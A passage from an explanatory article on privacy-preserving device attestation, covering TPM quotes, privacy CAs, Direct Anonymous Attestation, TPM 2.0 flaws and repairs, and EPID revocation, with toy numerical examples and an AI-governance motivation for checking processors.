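# Privacy-Preserving Device Attestation: Can Every Processor Prove Compliance Without Identifying Its Owner?

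## What is device attestation, and why could it become surveillance?

Device attestation is a signed statement by a device about its hardware or software, which a remote party, called the verifier, requests and checks. The device might be a phone, a laptop, a server or a graphics processor. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of the subject, gives the example of a bank that might refuse to transact with a machine that cannot show it is in a good state. Employers already use attestation this way. In the process described in Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health*, a work laptop sends a report on its security features to a management service, which compares the report with the employer's rules and then allows or blocks the laptop's access.

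Device attestation relies on hardware because software on a compromised machine can misreport the machine's state. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* explains that a rootkit, a kind of malware that starts before the antivirus program does, can make an infected computer look healthy to every ordinary check. Designers therefore keep the signing key and the record of what has loaded where ordinary software cannot alter them.

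### One exchange through a TPM

On a PC, the keys are usually held by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip or firmware component that also signs attestations. About a billion devices had one by 2016, according to *Privacy Concerns of TPM 2.0* (Loutfi and Jøsang, 2016).

The record starts at power-on. A small piece of startup code, which everyone has to take on trust because nothing runs before it, computes a hash of the firmware, meaning a short digest that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes. The firmware then hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and so on up, each layer hashing the next before it hands over control. Each of these hashes is a measurement, and it goes into one of the TPM's registers. Software cannot write to a register directly. It can only extend it, which means that the TPM joins the new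 measurement $m$ to the old contents and hashes the pair:

$$R_{new} = H(R_{old} \,\|\, m)$$

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order, and a recorded program cannot remove itself from the record unless the computer restarts. Nobody can read the measurements back from a hash, so the computer also keeps a log of what it measured.

Suppose a bank's server now wants to check a customer's laptop.

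1. The server sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The TPM hashes the relevant registers together and signs the result, along with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves the chip. Engineers call this signed package a quote.
3. The laptop returns the quote, the log and a certificate for the signing key.
4. The server follows the certificate back, signature by signature, to an authority it already trusts, which may be the chip's manufacturer. It checks the quote's signature, looks for its own nonce, and recomputes the register values from the log to see that they match.
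5. It compares the log with the software it is willing to accept, and decides.

The nonce prevents the laptop from reusing a quote made before an infection. The certificate chain is just as important. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without it, the verifier learns only that some key signed a hash.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a processor, follows the same pattern for a single program or virtual machine. The hardware measures the code inside the TEE at launch and signs the measurement with a key that the chip's maker has certified. This lets a customer check what a rented server is running without relying on the owner's word. In both cases, the evidence shows what software started, but not whether that software is any good or whether somebody has tampered with it since.

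### A permanent serial number

Each TPM contains a unique key pair called the endorsement key. According to Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation*, nobody can change or remove it. The manufacturer usually issues a certificate for the key, and that certificate is the best available evidence that the chip is genuine. The obvious design would sign every quote with this key.

Someone might use one laptop for a bank, a clinic's website and a forum where they post under a pseudonym. If all three ask for a quote signed with the endorsement key, they all receive the same public key and certificate. The bank knows the customer's name, so the bank and the forum could identify the poster by comparing records. Clearing cookies, switching browsers or reinstalling the operating system would not prevent this. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) rejects using the endorsement key directly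 because it would make all of a user's transactions linkable.

Most TPMs can't sign with the endorsement key. O'Reilly's *Platform Endorsement* notes that the private half of the key only decrypts, although some cloud providers' virtual TPMs do have a signing version. That restriction does not help with privacy. *Decrypt only EK* describes a workaround in which a verifier encrypts a challenge to the public half and checks whether the TPM can decrypt it. The verifier has to know the public half to do this, so it ends up holding the same serial number.

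A 2026 criminal case shows how investigators can use a stable identifier to link a device to a person. US prosecutors charged Peter Stokes, 19, with being a member of Scattered Spider, a group that the US Department of Justice connects to more than 100 network intrusions. According to the FBI affidavit covered in iTnews' *Microsoft device telemetry key to unmasking alleged Scattered Spider hacker*, Stokes used a virtual private network to hide a laptop's internet address while opening an account at ngrok, a service for tunnelling traffic. After a court order, Microsoft used ngrok's time-stamped records to find an identifier for the Windows installation involved. Investigators then matched other internet addresses where that identifier had appeared, in Tallinn, New York and Thailand, to logins on Stokes's Snapchat, Apple and Facebook accounts.

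These are allegations, and the identifier came from Windows telemetry, with no connection to the TPM. It was also weaker than an endorsement key because reinstalling Windows replaces it, as CyberInsider reports. Its usual purposes are crash reports and catching people who claim free trials twice. Although it did not contain a name, it could still help identify someone.

### The privacy CA

A crude way to make chips anonymous is to put the same secret key in all of them, so that no verifier can tell them apart. But Camenisch points out in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) that this fails as soon as one person extracts the key and publishes it, because verifiers can then no longer distinguish a real TPM from a fake. A workable design has to hide which chip is answering and still let somebody exclude a chip whose key has leaked. Much of the cryptography in this field exists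 to reconcile these two conflicting requirements.

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, first tried using an intermediary called a privacy certification authority, or privacy CA. The TPM generates a new key pair, called an attestation identity key. It sends the public half to the privacy CA and uses the endorsement key to prove that the new key is held in a genuine TPM. If the endorsement key is on the privacy CA's list of valid keys, the privacy CA issues a certificate for the new key. The TPM then signs its quotes with the new key, and the verifier sees the privacy CA's certificate but not the endorsement key. The laptop's owner can use one such key at the bank and another at the forum, and the two sites can't match them. The privacy CA can also remove a stolen endorsement key from its list if the key becomes public, and refuse a chip that requests suspiciously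 many certificates.

Relying on a privacy CA has two problems. First, it has to be online whenever a device needs a new key. An ordinary certification authority can sign offline, where attackers have trouble reaching it, but the privacy CA must be just as secure while answering requests all day. Second, the privacy CA knows which endorsement key is behind each temporary key, so if it cooperates with a verifier, or if its records leak, the verifier can identify the TPM. Camenisch thought the need for so much trust was the worse problem, because the verifier also has to rely on the privacy CA not to certify fakes, and it was unclear who would offer such a service.

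On Windows, Microsoft issues the certificate. Its cloud service first checks that the TPM is real, and Microsoft's *Glossary* calls the issuer of such certificates a "Privacy-CA". The practical fault appears in Microsoft's own instructions. For one common setup, Microsoft's *Device Health Attestation* requires each device to have direct internet access to fetch its certificate, and a Microsoft troubleshooting page lists a network problem as a possible cause when the certificate is missing and attestation fails. The deeper fault is that the service deals with both keys when it issues the certificate, so the owner's privacy depends on what Microsoft keeps and whom it tells.

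The Windows key may also last too long to count as temporary. Windows creates an attestation identity key when it sets up the TPM and signs with it at each boot, and Microsoft lists that key as the "device ID" in the health report its service issues. A substitute key protects the device's owner only if the device replaces it often. If the device kept the same key and sent it to many verifiers, the key would identify the device just as a serial number does.

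The Trusted Computing Group later adopted direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which removes the middleman from everyday transactions.

### Why anyone would check every processor

A compliance check is a request that a device prove it obeys a stated rule. An employee who dislikes an employer's check on a work laptop can at least do private things on a private machine. A universal check would cover every processor, so no unchecked machine would be left. The proposal comes mainly from people who want enforceable limits on AI, such as a cap on the computation a chip may devote to training a model. Gloria Z argues that parties to an agreement on dangerous AI would have strong incentives to cheat in secret, so the agreement needs verification, and chips are the easiest thing involved to count. Even small gaps in the count matter. By Gloria Z's rough calculation, 1% of a data centre with 10,000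 graphics processors could carry out $10^{24}$ operations, a threshold in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days. This argument is about data centres, and extending it to everybody's phone would require a further argument. Gloria Z also counts the erosion of personal privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst ways such a project could fail.

### Who might want to identify the owner

The verifier is the most obvious party that could use attestation for surveillance. It may want to recognise returning visitors or collect more data than the check requires, and a device that needs the service cannot easily refuse. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, a working draft by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026), calls this the "coercive" use of attestation and criticises earlier standards for considering it only in passing.

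The issuer is the party whose key certifies devices as members of a group or signs tokens for them. The privacy CA is an issuer. It doesn't have to see what the owner does at the bank or the forum, but it can identify the device.

The manufacturer can also identify the device, and for longer. Some of Intel's TPMs, which run as firmware, fetch their endorsement certificate from the manufacturer over the internet when the owner first sets up the computer. Loutfi and Jøsang object that the TPM 2.0 standard defines privacy only as protection from the remote parties who receive signatures, and does not list manufacturers as a threat. They add that TPM 2.0 allows the owner to replace the seed that generates the endorsement key, but also lets the computer's firmware certify the new keys with old ones, which links the two. On their reading, the manufacturer can still track a machine after its owner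 has tried to give it a new identity.

A state can compel any of these parties to hand over data, which can then be combined as if they had colluded. Two companies that would never share data with each other may both obey the same court. In the Stokes case, one affidavit included records from ngrok, Microsoft, Snapchat, Apple and Facebook.

Finally, anyone watching the network can see addresses and times, as well as the attestation itself if it isn't encrypted. Better signatures don't hide the addresses. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008) say in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that a protocol can give privacy only if the channel underneath it supports anonymity. Privacy also depends on the owner's computer, since malicious software there can attach a name to every message the TPM sends.

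### Four separate goals

A scheme can protect privacy against one of these parties but not another, so it helps to separate privacy into four goals.

Anonymity means that an attestation could have come from any device in some set, called the anonymity set. The larger the set, the stronger the anonymity. A device's owner is well hidden if any of ten million laptops could have produced the attestation, but hardly hidden if only a dozen prototypes could have.

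Unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether two attestations came from the same device. A temporary key that the owner uses at the forum for a year is anonymous because the forum cannot identify the machine, but the forum can still link every visit. One identifying detail, such as a delivery address, would then reveal who made all of them. Smyth and colleagues compare linkable items to two documents with the same handwritten signature. They also note that unlinkability is meaningless without anonymity, since anyone who can identify the device each time can link its actions.

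Hiding the configuration is a separate problem, because the exchange described above gives the verifier a list of the owner's software. A verifier can use that list to reject people for running the wrong operating system, and an attacker can use it to choose which known flaw to try. The list can also undo the other two goals, because the combination of peripherals, programs and settings can be unique to one machine even if no single entry is unusual. Ounsworth and colleagues warn that designers easily overlook such fingerprints.

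Resistance to collusion means that the other protections hold even when several parties pool what they know. The privacy CA design does not provide this, because fresh keys protect the owner when the bank and the forum work together, but not when either of them works with the privacy CA.

### Three cryptographic tools

A blind signature is a signature on a message that the signer cannot see when signing or recognise later. It works like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the document inside. The owner then takes out the signed document. The signer can later confirm the signature, but cannot tell which envelope the document came from.

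A group signature lets any member of a group sign on the group's behalf. A verifier checks the signature with one public key for the whole group, and learns that a member signed but not which one. In many versions, a group manager can identify the signer.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A device could use one to show that its firmware is recent enough without disclosing the version.

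Camenisch starts from a short protocol by Claus Schnorr, in which a prover shows that they know a secret number $x$ behind a public value $y = g^x$. With large numbers, nobody knows a practical way to compute $x$ from $y$. The prover picks a random $r$ and sends $t = g^r$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$. The prover answers with $s = r - cx$, and the verifier accepts if $g^s y^c = t$.

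For example, let $g = 2$ and keep only remainders after division by 23. Powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. If the secret is $x = 7$, the public value is $y = g^x = 13$. The prover picks $r = 5$ and sends $t = g^r = 9$. Given the challenge $c = 3$, the prover computes $r - cx = 5 - 21 = -16$, which is 6 modulo 11, and sends 6. The verifier computes $2^6 \times 13^3$, gets 9, and accepts because this matches $t$.

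A cheat who does not know $x$ can prepare a correct answer to only one challenge for each $t$, because correct answers to two would be enough to calculate $x$. With a challenge of $k$ bits, the chance of guessing the challenge in advance is 1 in $2^k$. The verifier learns nothing about $x$, because anyone could forge an equally good record of the exchange by choosing $s$ and $c$ first and computing $t$ from them. The exchange therefore convinces only the person who chose the challenge after seeing $t$.

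To turn the proof into a signature, the prover calculates the challenge by hashing $t$ together with the message, instead of waiting for one. Nobody can control the output of a good hash function, so the prover still cannot choose a convenient challenge. Anyone can check the signature later.

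## How can a chip prove it is genuine without saying which chip it is?

In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen proposed direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which the Trusted Computing Group adopted in version 1.2 of the TPM standard. A TPM contacts an issuer once, uses its endorsement key to show that it is genuine, and receives a certificate. It can then prove to any verifier that it holds a certificate without showing the certificate. Even the issuer cannot tell which TPM made the proof.

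Camenisch compares DAA to a group signature with no manager who can identify the signer. The group consists of every TPM the issuer has certified. Because nobody can identify the signer, the scheme needs another way to exclude a chip whose key has leaked. Every DAA signature therefore includes a tag calculated from the chip's secret.

### Setup

The issuer multiplies two large secret primes to get a number $n$, and publishes $n$ along with three other numbers, $R$, $S$ and $Z$. As in the Schnorr example, the arithmetic keeps only remainders, this time after division by $n$. A certificate on a secret number $f$ consists of three numbers, $A$, $e$ and $v$, for which

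$$A^e R^f S^v = Z \pmod n$$

where $e$ is prime. Anyone can choose $e$ and $v$, but finding the $A$ that goes with them means taking an $e$-th root modulo $n$. Nobody knows a practical way to do that without the two primes, so only the issuer can make certificates.

The owner also needs protection from the issuer, because badly formed values of $R$, $S$ and $Z$ could undermine the owner's privacy. The issuer therefore publishes a zero-knowledge proof that $R$ and $Z$ are powers of $S$. It has to do this only once, and Camenisch suggests that one representative could check the proof for all users.

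### Join

The TPM gets its certificate through a protocol called join. The issuer sees the endorsement key here, but never learns $f$.

1. The TPM picks $f$ at random, along with a second random number $v_1$. It sends the issuer $U = R^f S^{v_1}$. The factor $S^{v_1}$ works like an envelope: some value of $v_1$ would produce the same $U$ from almost any $f$, so $U$ gives away practically nothing about $f$.
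2. The TPM proves in zero knowledge that it knows the $f$ and $v_1$ inside $U$.
3. The issuer encrypts a random number to the TPM's endorsement key. The TPM decrypts it, hashes it together with $U$ and returns the hash, which shows that $U$ came from the chip with that endorsement key.
4. The issuer picks a prime $e$ and a random number $v_2$, computes $A = (Z / (U S^{v_2}))^{1/e}$, and sends back all three. It also proves that it computed $A$ correctly.
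5. The TPM adds $v_1$ and $v_2$ to get $v$. The numbers $A$, $e$ and $v$ now form a valid certificate on $f$.

As a small example, let $n = 77$, $S = 4$, $R = 64$ and $Z = 23$, and let the TPM's secret be $f = 7$. The TPM picks $v_1 = 2$ and sends the issuer $U = 64^7 \times 4^2 \bmod 77 = 9$. The issuer, which sees $U$ but not $f$, picks $e = 11$ and $v_2 = 8$. It knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$, so it can take the eleventh root, and it returns $A = 58$ with $e$ and $v_2$. The TPM sets $v = 2 + 8 = 10$. It now has a valid certificate on $f$, because $58^{11} \times 64^7 \times 4^{10} \bmod 77 = 23$, which equals $Z$.

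In this original version, Join's security proof holds only if the issuer handles TPMs in small batches, of perhaps 20 to 30, and finishes or abandons each batch before starting the next. The designers knew ways to avoid this limit, but those would have needed much more code inside the TPM.

### Sign

If the TPM showed a verifier its certificate, $A$ would identify the chip just as a serial number does. To disguise $A$, the computer picks a random $r$, replaces $A$ with $A S^{-r}$, and replaces $v$ with $v + er$. The changes cancel out, so the equation still holds. In the small example, $r = 3$ turns $A$ from 58 into 37 and $v$ from 10 into 43, and the product still leaves a remainder of 23. The verifier sees only the disguised $A$, which looks like a random number and differs in every signature. The computer and TPM then prove in zero knowledge that they know the remaining values, $e$, $f$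 and $v$.

The proof also has to show that the tag and the certificate contain the same secret, $f$. The tag is a number called the base, raised to the power $f$. Without this check, a cheat could make the tag with some other number in place of $f$ and avoid detection. The prover therefore runs two Schnorr proofs side by side, one for the certificate and one for the tag, and uses the same random number, challenge and response for $f$ in both.

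In the earlier Schnorr example, the secret was 7, the random number 5, the challenge 3 and the response 6. The prover can also show that $3^7$, which is 2, contains the same secret by sending a second opening message, $3^5 = 13$. The verifier then checks that $2^6 \times 13^3 = 9$, as before, and that $3^6 \times 2^3 = 13$. The same response, 6, satisfies both equations. Someone who had used different secrets could pass both checks only by guessing the challenge in advance. DAA uses one equation for the certificate and the other for the tag.

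Hashing turns the proof into a signature, and the hash covers the verifier's nonce and the message. The message can be an attestation identity key that the TPM has just generated. The TPM then signs its quotes with that key, as it would if a privacy CA had certified it.

### Verify

The verifier needs the issuer's public numbers and a list of any secrets that have leaked. It recalculates the hash to check the proof, confirms that the base is the one it asked for, and tests the tag against the list. It never has to contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't find out where the TPM has been used.

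The verifier learns only that a TPM certified by this issuer signed the message, so the anonymity set is all the TPMs that joined with the same issuer. If each manufacturer ran its own issuer, the signature would reveal the manufacturer, and a small manufacturer's customers would have a smaller anonymity set.

### The TPM and the host divide the work

A TPM is a small chip with limited resources, so DAA leaves as much of the work as possible to the host, the computer that contains the TPM. After join, the host stores $A$ and $e$ while the TPM keeps $f$ and $v$, so each has only part of the certificate. When signing, the TPM computes the tag and the parts of the proof that involve $f$ and $v$. The host disguises $A$, handles $e$, and assembles the signature.

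Camenisch leaves the calculations that protect privacy to the host, since malware there can attach a name to the TPM's messages anyway. But everything that depends on $f$ stays in the chip, so that malware on the host cannot sign without the TPM. Camenisch also claims that under DAA, anonymity returns once the owner removes the malware. Smyth, Ryan and Chen thought the host had too much to do, and Smyth and colleagues showed how a corrupt administrator could exploit this to violate privacy.

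### Tags and basenames

The owner's privacy depends mainly on how the host chooses the base. The host can either pick a random base for each signature or derive one by hashing a basename, which is usually based on the verifier's name.

For a toy example, take a TPM whose secret is $f = 7$ and again keep remainders after division by 23.

| Visit | Base | Tag (base⁷ mod 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, every visit | 2 | 13 |
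| Site B, every visit | 3 | 2 |
| Site C, random base, Monday | 4 | 8 |
| Site C, random base, Tuesday | 9 | 4 |

Site A sees the tag 13 every time, so it can recognise a returning machine without knowing whose it is. Site B always sees 2, so the two sites can't match their records by comparing tags. Site C can't even tell that Monday's visitor came back on Tuesday.

With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret and link all four rows. Real groups are much larger. Camenisch's example parameters use a 1,632-bit modulus and allow more than $10^{62}$ values of $f$. At that size, nobody knows a practical way to compute $f$ from a tag, or to tell whether two tags with different bases come from the same secret.

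If a basename includes the date as well as the site's name, the site can link a machine's visits within one day but not from one day to the next. Camenisch describes a full range from identification to anonymity and leaves the choice to policy.

In practice, the verifier largely determines whether an owner's visits can be linked, because it decides whether to accept random bases. If a service insists on a permanent basename, the owner must either be recognisable there or go elsewhere. The mathematics also allows two companies to ask for the same basename. If the host agreed, they would receive the same tag and could link the owner's visits to both, so the owner needs software that refuses such requests.

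Verifiers have a legitimate reason to want a basename. If a thief extracts $f$ from one TPM and installs it on thousands of machines, they will all produce the same tag at site A. Site A can reject that tag if it appears implausibly often, even if nobody has published the key. Site C can't do this because every visit looks new. The issuer makes a similar check during join, when the TPM must supply a tag whose base comes from the issuer's name. The issuer can then refuse a TPM that keeps requesting certificates on new secrets.

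### Rejecting a chip whose key is public

Suppose somebody breaks into the TPM in the example and posts $f = 7$ online. Site A calculates $2^7$, gets 13, and rejects every signature with the tag 13. Site B calculates $3^7$, gets 2, and rejects every signature with the tag 2. The check also works with random bases, because each signature includes its base. Site C can raise that base to the power 7 and reject the signature if the result matches the tag.

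No authority has to approve the list of broken keys. If someone publishes a complete certificate with its secret, anyone can check that they satisfy the issuer's equation, which proves that they came from a real certified chip. Checking a chip against the list also takes fairly little computation, because the verifier needs one exponentiation per listed key, with an exponent of about 200 bits, and Camenisch expected the list to be short.

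This check can cost honest owners their privacy if their chip is compromised. Anyone who has kept old DAA signatures can test them against the published secret in the same way and link all of that TPM's past signatures. The check also fails if the thief keeps the key private, so Intel's extension of DAA, EPID, lets verifiers exclude a device by using one of its past signatures.

### From RSA to elliptic curves

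The certificate described above relies on the same hard problem as RSA encryption, and it needs large numbers. In Camenisch's parameters, $n$ has 2,048 bits and $v$ has 2,536. Elliptic curves can give similar security with numbers of around 256 bits. Brickell, Chen and Li (2008), in *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation*, built a version of DAA on elliptic curves with much shorter keys and signatures. Brickell and Li (2010), in *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources*, designed another that was about five times more efficient for the TPM than a then-recent scheme by Chen.

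These versions use a pairing, a function $e$ that takes a point from each of two groups and moves exponents outside: $e(g^x, h^y) = e(g, h)^{xy}$. A verifier can use it to check how secret exponents relate to each other without knowing them. In one family of schemes, the issuer has two secret numbers, $x$ and $y$, and a certificate on $f$ consists of three points:

$$P, \qquad Q = P^y, \qquad W = P^{x + xyf}$$

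To disguise this certificate, the host raises all three points to the same random power. The issuer does not know $f$, so it needs the TPM's help to create the certificate. The issuer sends $Q$, the TPM returns $Q^f$, and the issuer computes $W = (P \cdot Q^f)^x$. The TPM therefore has to compute the $f$-th power of a point that someone else chose, which later caused trouble.

In TPM 2.0, the Trusted Computing Group switched to elliptic curves and simplified the chip's job. The TPM produces only a Schnorr proof that it knows $f$, and the host builds the rest of the signature around that proof. The same chip can therefore support several versions of DAA, including versions invented after the chip was made. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen et al., 2017) calls the idea "rather beautiful" and then explains what was wrong with it.

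### What was wrong with TPM 2.0

In the original TPM 2.0 interface, the host could give the TPM any point $g$. The TPM picked a random $r$ and returned $E = g^r$. After receiving a challenge $c$, it returned $s = r + cf$. (TPM 2.0 adds where the earlier example subtracted, which makes no difference to the idea.) These answers satisfy

$$g^s = g^r \cdot (g^f)^c = E \cdot (g^f)^c$$

so the host can divide $g^s$ by $E$ and take the $c$-th root, which is easy in this kind of group, to obtain $g^f$. The host can therefore get the TPM to raise any point it likes to the power $f$. Cryptographers call this a static Diffie-Hellman oracle.

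An attacker can feed each answer back in as the next question and collect $g^f$, $g^{f^2}$, $g^{f^3}$ and so on. A long enough sequence makes $f$ much easier to calculate. On the kind of 256-bit curve that TPMs use for DAA, this reduces security from 128 bits to 85. An attack would take about nine trillion times fewer steps than the designers intended, although $2^{85}$ steps is still an enormous amount of work.

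Malware can damage privacy without such effort. If it infects a laptop in June, it can take a signature that somebody sent in March, give the TPM the random base from that signature, and compare the TPM's output with the signature's tag. A match shows that this laptop signed it. The owner loses the anonymity of everything they signed in March, even though the laptop was clean then, and removing the malware does not restore it.

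The security proof also had a problem. The TPM's designers had published an argument that the host could not forge an attestation to a message the TPM had never approved. Such a proof uses a simulated TPM that doesn't know $f$ and produces convincing answers by choosing $c$ and $s$ first, much as a forger can fake the record of a Schnorr proof. The simulator must then make the right message hash to $c$, but the host may hash many messages before deciding which to use, and the simulator can only guess which one that will be. Camenisch and colleagues concluded that the proof was wrong and that a correct one seemed impossible for that interface. The designers therefore no longer had a guarantee against forgery, but nobody had shown that forgery was possible.

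Faulty proofs had been a wider problem for DAA. *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, by Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, found that existing security definitions for DAA were so loose that insecure protocols could satisfy them.

### The repair

Other researchers had already proposed fixes, but these created new problems. One fix made a valid proof possible by having the TPM add a random nonce to each signature. But the nonce also appeared in the finished signature, so a TPM with a backdoor could use it to leak the owner's identity or even $f$, while the host would see only a random-looking number.

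Camenisch and colleagues solved this by having the TPM and host choose the nonce together. The TPM picks its half first and sends the host a hash of it, so it cannot change that half after seeing the host's. The host then picks its own half, and the signature uses a combination of both, which is random if the host is honest. The host also mixes its own randomness into the rest of the proof, so the signature stays anonymous even if the manufacturer built the TPM to spy on its owner. Originally, the owner had to trust both the TPM and the host for privacy, but with this change the owner has to trust only the host.

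To close the oracle, the TPM now accepts a string of text from the host instead of a point, and hashes the text to produce the point itself. The host can no longer submit the result of its previous query, or a random base from an old signature, because it can't find text that hashes to a point of its choice.

This complicated the three-point certificate above, because the issuer has to know how $Q$ relates to $P$ and cannot get such a $Q$ from a hash. Camenisch and colleagues had to design a new way to issue that certificate and a new version of EPID's revocation by signature. Both need small changes to existing TPM commands. By the time of the 2017 paper, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of the changes and was reviewing the rest.

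### How many chips can do this today?

DAA is common in specifications and chips, but examples of its use are much harder to find. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) names DAA and EPID as the largest deployments of anonymous credential technology, on billions of devices. It describes DAA as present in "any" TPM.

Measurements suggest that not every TPM 2.0 chip supports DAA. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) collected data on 78 versions of TPM 2.0 firmware from six vendors. Of the versions they tested for it, 89% listed ECDAA, the elliptic-curve form of DAA, and 87% supported the special curve used with it. These percentages count firmware versions, not machines, so a version found in millions of laptops counts the same as a rare one.

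Support for DAA seems to be declining in newer chips. The manufacturer Nuvoton dropped ECDAA and the curve it uses from the latest Nuvoton firmware in the sample. Microsoft's firmware for Pluton, a security processor built into the main chip, listed ECDAA but lacked the curve. The standard for PCs has made ECDAA, its curve and the command that starts a DAA signature optional since version 1.05, according to the change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025).

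Chips that support ECDAA may implement it differently. Svenda and colleagues found that the calculation changed in revisions 1.35 and 1.36 of the TPM standard, and that some chips that nominally followed an older revision already used the new method. Two Nuvoton versions produced ECDAA signatures that were not valid under any revision the researchers could find. Somebody would probably have noticed sooner if many services had been checking these signatures.

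### Does anyone ask for these signatures?

The clearest evidence of disuse comes from the web. WebAuthn, the standard that lets people log in to websites with passkeys and security keys, once included ECDAA as a way for a security key to show that it was genuine. De Water (2020) found no support for it in the source code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, or in the industry's register of security keys. A month later, Langley (2020) removed ECDAA from the standard. This evidence is old and concerns only web logins, but a large public system offered DAA and apparently nobody used it there.

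The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, kept its own version. Its *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) defines how to sign and verify, but treats the technical details of join as out of scope. Somebody still has to run an issuer, check endorsement keys and certify every device.

Ordinary attestation still begins by identifying the device to the verifier, a step that DAA was supposed to eliminate. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring a computer's firmware, describes a basic protocol in which the verifier first receives the device's endorsement key certificate. An employer checking its own laptops has little reason to object, since it wants to know which laptop it is checking.

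The Internet Engineering Task Force has tried to add DAA to its general architecture for attestation. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) adds a DAA issuer to the architecture and explains how the other roles relate to it. The draft reached the working group's last call, the stage for final comments, but expired in September 2026, six months after its latest revision. A new version could revive it, but the effort has not yet produced a published standard.

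Quantum computers create a further difficulty. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announces two TPM algorithms that should withstand quantum attacks, ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys. The group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) confirms that the latest rules for PCs require ML-DSA. ML-DSA is an ordinary signature scheme, in which each signer has a recognisable public key, so it cannot replace DAA.

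A large quantum computer could calculate $f$ from a single DAA tag. Anyone who had stored a TPM's signatures could then link all of them, including those with random bases. An issuer that had kept its join records could also match $f$ to the TPM's endorsement key.

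## How can a device be expelled if nobody knows which one it is?

DAA can exclude a broken chip only if somebody publishes the chip's secret or the verifier requires a fixed basename. A fixed basename, unlike random bases, also makes every honest owner's visits linkable.

*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) points out two further gaps. A verifier that catches a bad chip under its own basename can't usefully warn other verifiers, because the chip's tag differs at each one. If the issuer discovers after join that a chip was compromised, it can't withdraw the certificate, because it never learned the secret that would let verifiers recognise the chip's signatures.

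An attacker who extracts a device's attestation key has reason to keep it secret. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) gives the example of a server that supplies content-protection keys to genuine devices. The attacker uses the stolen attestation key to obtain a content key, then builds the content key into a program that copies films. The attestation key never becomes public, but anyone who finds the program can extract the content key, and the server's records show which signature was used to request it. The server's operator then has a signature from the compromised device but doesn't know which device made it.

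Brickell and Li, who both worked at Intel, designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) so that this one signature is enough to exclude the device.

### Three ways to revoke

EPID keeps DAA's certificate, secret and tag, and adds a revocation manager that publishes lists of excluded devices. The issuer can fill this role. A device can be listed in three ways.

**By private key.** The manager lists any secret $f$ that has leaked, and verifiers test each tag against it, as in DAA.

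The manager can expel a device by adding the base and tag from an offending signature to the signature revocation list. From then on, every device that signs must prove that it did not make any signature on the list.

The issuer keeps the tag that each device supplied during join. To expel a device, the issuer sends that device's tag to the manager, and every signer must then prove that its own tag on the same base would be different.

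Publishing $f$ exposes all of a device's old signatures, as it does in DAA. Brickell and Li describe this exposure as a deliberate penalty. Listing a signature exposes much less, because nobody can use its base and tag to recognise the device's other signatures.

Before adding a base and tag to a list, the manager must check that they come from a valid signature, or a malicious verifier could submit numbers of its own choosing. The manager also needs evidence that the signer's device has been broken into. *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a set of slides by Brickell and Li, describes a customer who registers a device with Citibank. The device creates a login key and uses EPID to sign a statement that the private half is held securely inside the device. If that private half later turns up in malware, the bank can show the manager both the key and the signed statement, which together are convincing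 evidence that somebody has broken into the device.

### How a device proves that it did not sign

Suppose the list contains a base $B_i$ and a tag $K_i$. The device has to show that its own secret would not turn $B_i$ into $K_i$, without revealing the secret or the tag it would produce from $B_i$.

1. The verifier sends a message, a nonce and the current list, which carries the manager's signature.
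2. The device checks the manager's signature. It then raises each listed base to the power $f$ and compares the result with the listed tag. If they match, the device knows that the manager has revoked it, and stops.
3. Otherwise, the device signs the message as in DAA, with a new random base $B$ and the tag $K = B^f$.
4. For each entry on the list, it picks a random number $x$ and computes

$$U = B_i^x, \qquad V = K_i^x, \qquad W = U^f$$

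5. It proves that $U$ and $V$ contain the same $x$, and that $W$ contains the same $f$ as its own tag, $K$. It does this with Schnorr proofs that share a response, as DAA does for the certificate and the tag.
6. The verifier checks the proofs and rejects the signature if $V = W$ for any entry.

If the device made the listed signature, then $K_i = B_i^f$, so $V$ and $W$ both equal $B_i^{xf}$ and the verifier sees that they match. If another device made it, $V$ and $W$ differ. A revoked device can't avoid detection by using a different secret in $W$, because the proof shows that $W$ and $K$ use the same secret, and the rest of the signature shows that this secret is the one certified.

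For a toy example, take the device from the previous section, whose secret is 7, and again keep remainders after division by 23. The list contains a signature by a broken device whose secret is 5. Its base was 4, so its tag was $4^5 = 12$. The honest device picks $x = 3$ and computes:

- $U = 4^3 = 18$
- $V = 12^3 = 3$
- $W = 18^7 = 6$

The verifier accepts because 3 and 6 are different. If the broken device used the same $x$, it would get the same $U$ and $V$, but its $W$ would be $18^5 = 3$. The verifier would reject it because both numbers would be 3.

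### Why the numbers must change every time

The random $x$ may look unnecessary, because the honest device could calculate $4^7 = 8$, prove that it did so correctly, and let the verifier see that 8 is not 12.

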